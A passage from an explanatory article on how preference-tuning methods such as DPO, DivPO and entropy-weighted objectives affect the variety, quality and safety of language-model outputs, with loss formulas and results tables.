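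Verbalised sampling could also help test the claim about safe defaults. A researcher could ask a model for a tree and for a fictional family's religion, first directly and then by requesting several answers with their probabilities. If the second method produced many kinds of tree but the family was still almost always "not especially religious", a general habit of giving the most typical answer wouldn't explain the difference. Caution about religion would be a better explanation, provided the base model had named a range of faiths. Tests using poems, jokes and US states can't show this, because none of them is a sensitive category.

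### Rewarding rare answers that are good enough

Lanchantin and colleagues change the training instead. Ordinary DPO often takes the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Their method, diverse preference optimisation (DivPO), chooses the pairs differently:

1. The model writes many answers to one prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers close to the top score form a good group, and answers close to the bottom score form a poor group. A threshold, ρ, sets how close they must be, as a percentage of the range of scores.
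3. The rarest answer in the good group becomes the preferred one, and the most common answer in the poor group becomes the rejected one.

Training then uses the standard DPO loss. If p is an answer's current probability, b is its probability in the starting model, and c and r mark the preferred and rejected answers, the loss is

−ln σ((1 ÷ β) × [ln(p_c ÷ b_c) − ln(p_r ÷ b_r)]), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

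The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. As elsewhere, a larger β means a weaker pull towards the starting model.

In one test, models invented 10,000 people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The table shows how many different answers each model gave per 100 correctly formatted outputs.

| | First names | Cities | Jobs | Outputs in correct format |
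|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.5 | 13.8 | 27.9 | 46% |
| Llama after DPO | 11.6 | 3.2 | 10.8 | 100% |
| Llama after DivPO | 52.0 | 45.4 | 65.0 | 99.8% |

GPT-4o used 38 different jobs for 10,000 people. DPO and DivPO are the fairest comparison because the original Llama has fewer than half as many usable outputs, and smaller samples tend to have a higher share of distinct answers. A separate reward model gave all four similar quality scores.

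DivPO may have produced too much variety. It gave 10,000 generated people about 6,500 different jobs, whereas many real people share jobs such as nurse or driver. The method rewards whatever is rare in the model's own output, so it increases variety but isn't designed to match any real population.

A second test shows the downside of more variety. Models listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title, and repeated this 16 times per title. The last column shows how often a reward model scored each model's replies above the original Llama's.

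| | Different words per title | Average reward | Beats original Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 48 | 0.118 | – |
| DPO | 31 | 0.176 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34 | 0.172 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54 | 0.165 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72 | 0.145 | 40% |

At 10%, DivPO gains a little variety with almost no loss of quality. At 50%, its replies contain more than twice as many different words as DPO's but lose to the original model more often than they win. The same reward model chose the training pairs and scored the results, so people might judge the quality differently. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test for harmful or false answers. In the test with invented people, training rewarded only the correct format, so it would have treated an offensive job title like any other.

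DivPO would make a model vary its choices more among safe topics but avoid sensitive ones more strongly. In the invented example of debate topics, gun control and abortion had a penalty of 0.30, while school uniforms, homework and zoos had 0.05 or less. With ρ at 20%, the good group includes every topic within 0.06 of the top score. The three safe topics all qualify, and whichever is rarest becomes the preferred answer, so the differences between their penalties no longer matter. Gun control and abortion fall into the poor group, and training makes them rarer. A developer could therefore report a large gain in variety from a model that avoids sensitive topics more than before.

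### Giving entropy its own weight

The KL penalty in ordinary preference tuning has two parts. One rewards entropy, and the other rewards answers that the starting model already considered likely. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, weight the two parts separately. With τ as the weight on entropy and κ as the weight on the starting model, training maximises

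Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ − τ Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ + κ Σᵢ pᵢ ln bᵢ

and the optimum is

pᵢ ∝ bᵢ^(κ ÷ τ) × exp(rᵢ ÷ τ)

If τ and κ both equal 1 ÷ β, this is the ordinary formula. Raising τ alone gives the ordinary optimum with every probability raised to the power κ ÷ τ and then rescaled. A higher temperature does the same thing, but to single tokens instead of whole answers.

In the country example with equal rewards, setting τ to five times κ changes the shares of Canada, Kenya and Peru from 60%, 30% and 10% to 39%, 34% and 27%. The method can therefore reduce a default inherited from the starting model, which weakening the KL penalty can't do.

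The extra entropy also makes bad answers more likely. In the dog's name example at β = 50, the same change lowers Biscuit's share from 98.7% to 57%, but it raises the share of Gravy, the lowest-scoring name, from about one in 73 billion to 0.4%. If the lowest-scoring answer were a slur, users would see it about once in 250 requests. DivPO's threshold guards against this as long as the reward model scores the slur below it.

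The entropy term never changes the order of the answers, so it can't make Peru more common than Canada. A developer who wants a particular mix needs either a method that includes the mix in its objective, such as stance-distribution matching, or fine-tuning on examples that already have that mix.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special tokens that each select a different way of answering, so a user or program can request variety.

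None of these training studies measures variety and harm in the same outputs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) come closer in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained models on pairs in which a larger "teacher" model's answer always counted as better than the original one. With one tuning method, a moderation tool rated about 96% of Olmo 3 7B's answers to prompts about violence as safe, up from 48% for the base model. Training pairs made this way also caused mode collapse, but they measured that on summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. Avoiding harm is unlikely to have made those summaries alike. Learning from a single teacher explains it better, and a developer might be able to keep the gain in safety without losing variety by using several teachers.

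### When one answer is better

Variety is a fault when a task has only one correct answer or needs consistency. A model asked for Spain's emergency number should say 112 every time, identical essays should get the same mark, and a character should keep the same name throughout a novel. Programs that read a model's output also need a fixed format. The original Llama used the requested format for fewer than half of the people it invented. Every training method that Lanchantin and colleagues tried, including those that reduced variety, raised that share above 97%.

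A consistent answer can also be better when the truth is uncertain. If a patient's symptoms fit both appendicitis and a kidney stone, a model that picked one diagnosis at random would match the probabilities across many patients but could mislead each of them. The patient needs to hear both possibilities every time they ask. Likewise, a fair survey of the arguments, repeated each time, helps someone who asks whether 16-year-olds should vote more than an argument for a randomly chosen side.

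Variety can be useful during training even when the final answer should never vary. *PRISM* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning stalls on maths and programming problems when every attempt is a variant of the same solution, because the rewards then provide no information about other approaches. Its method keeps the attempts varied.
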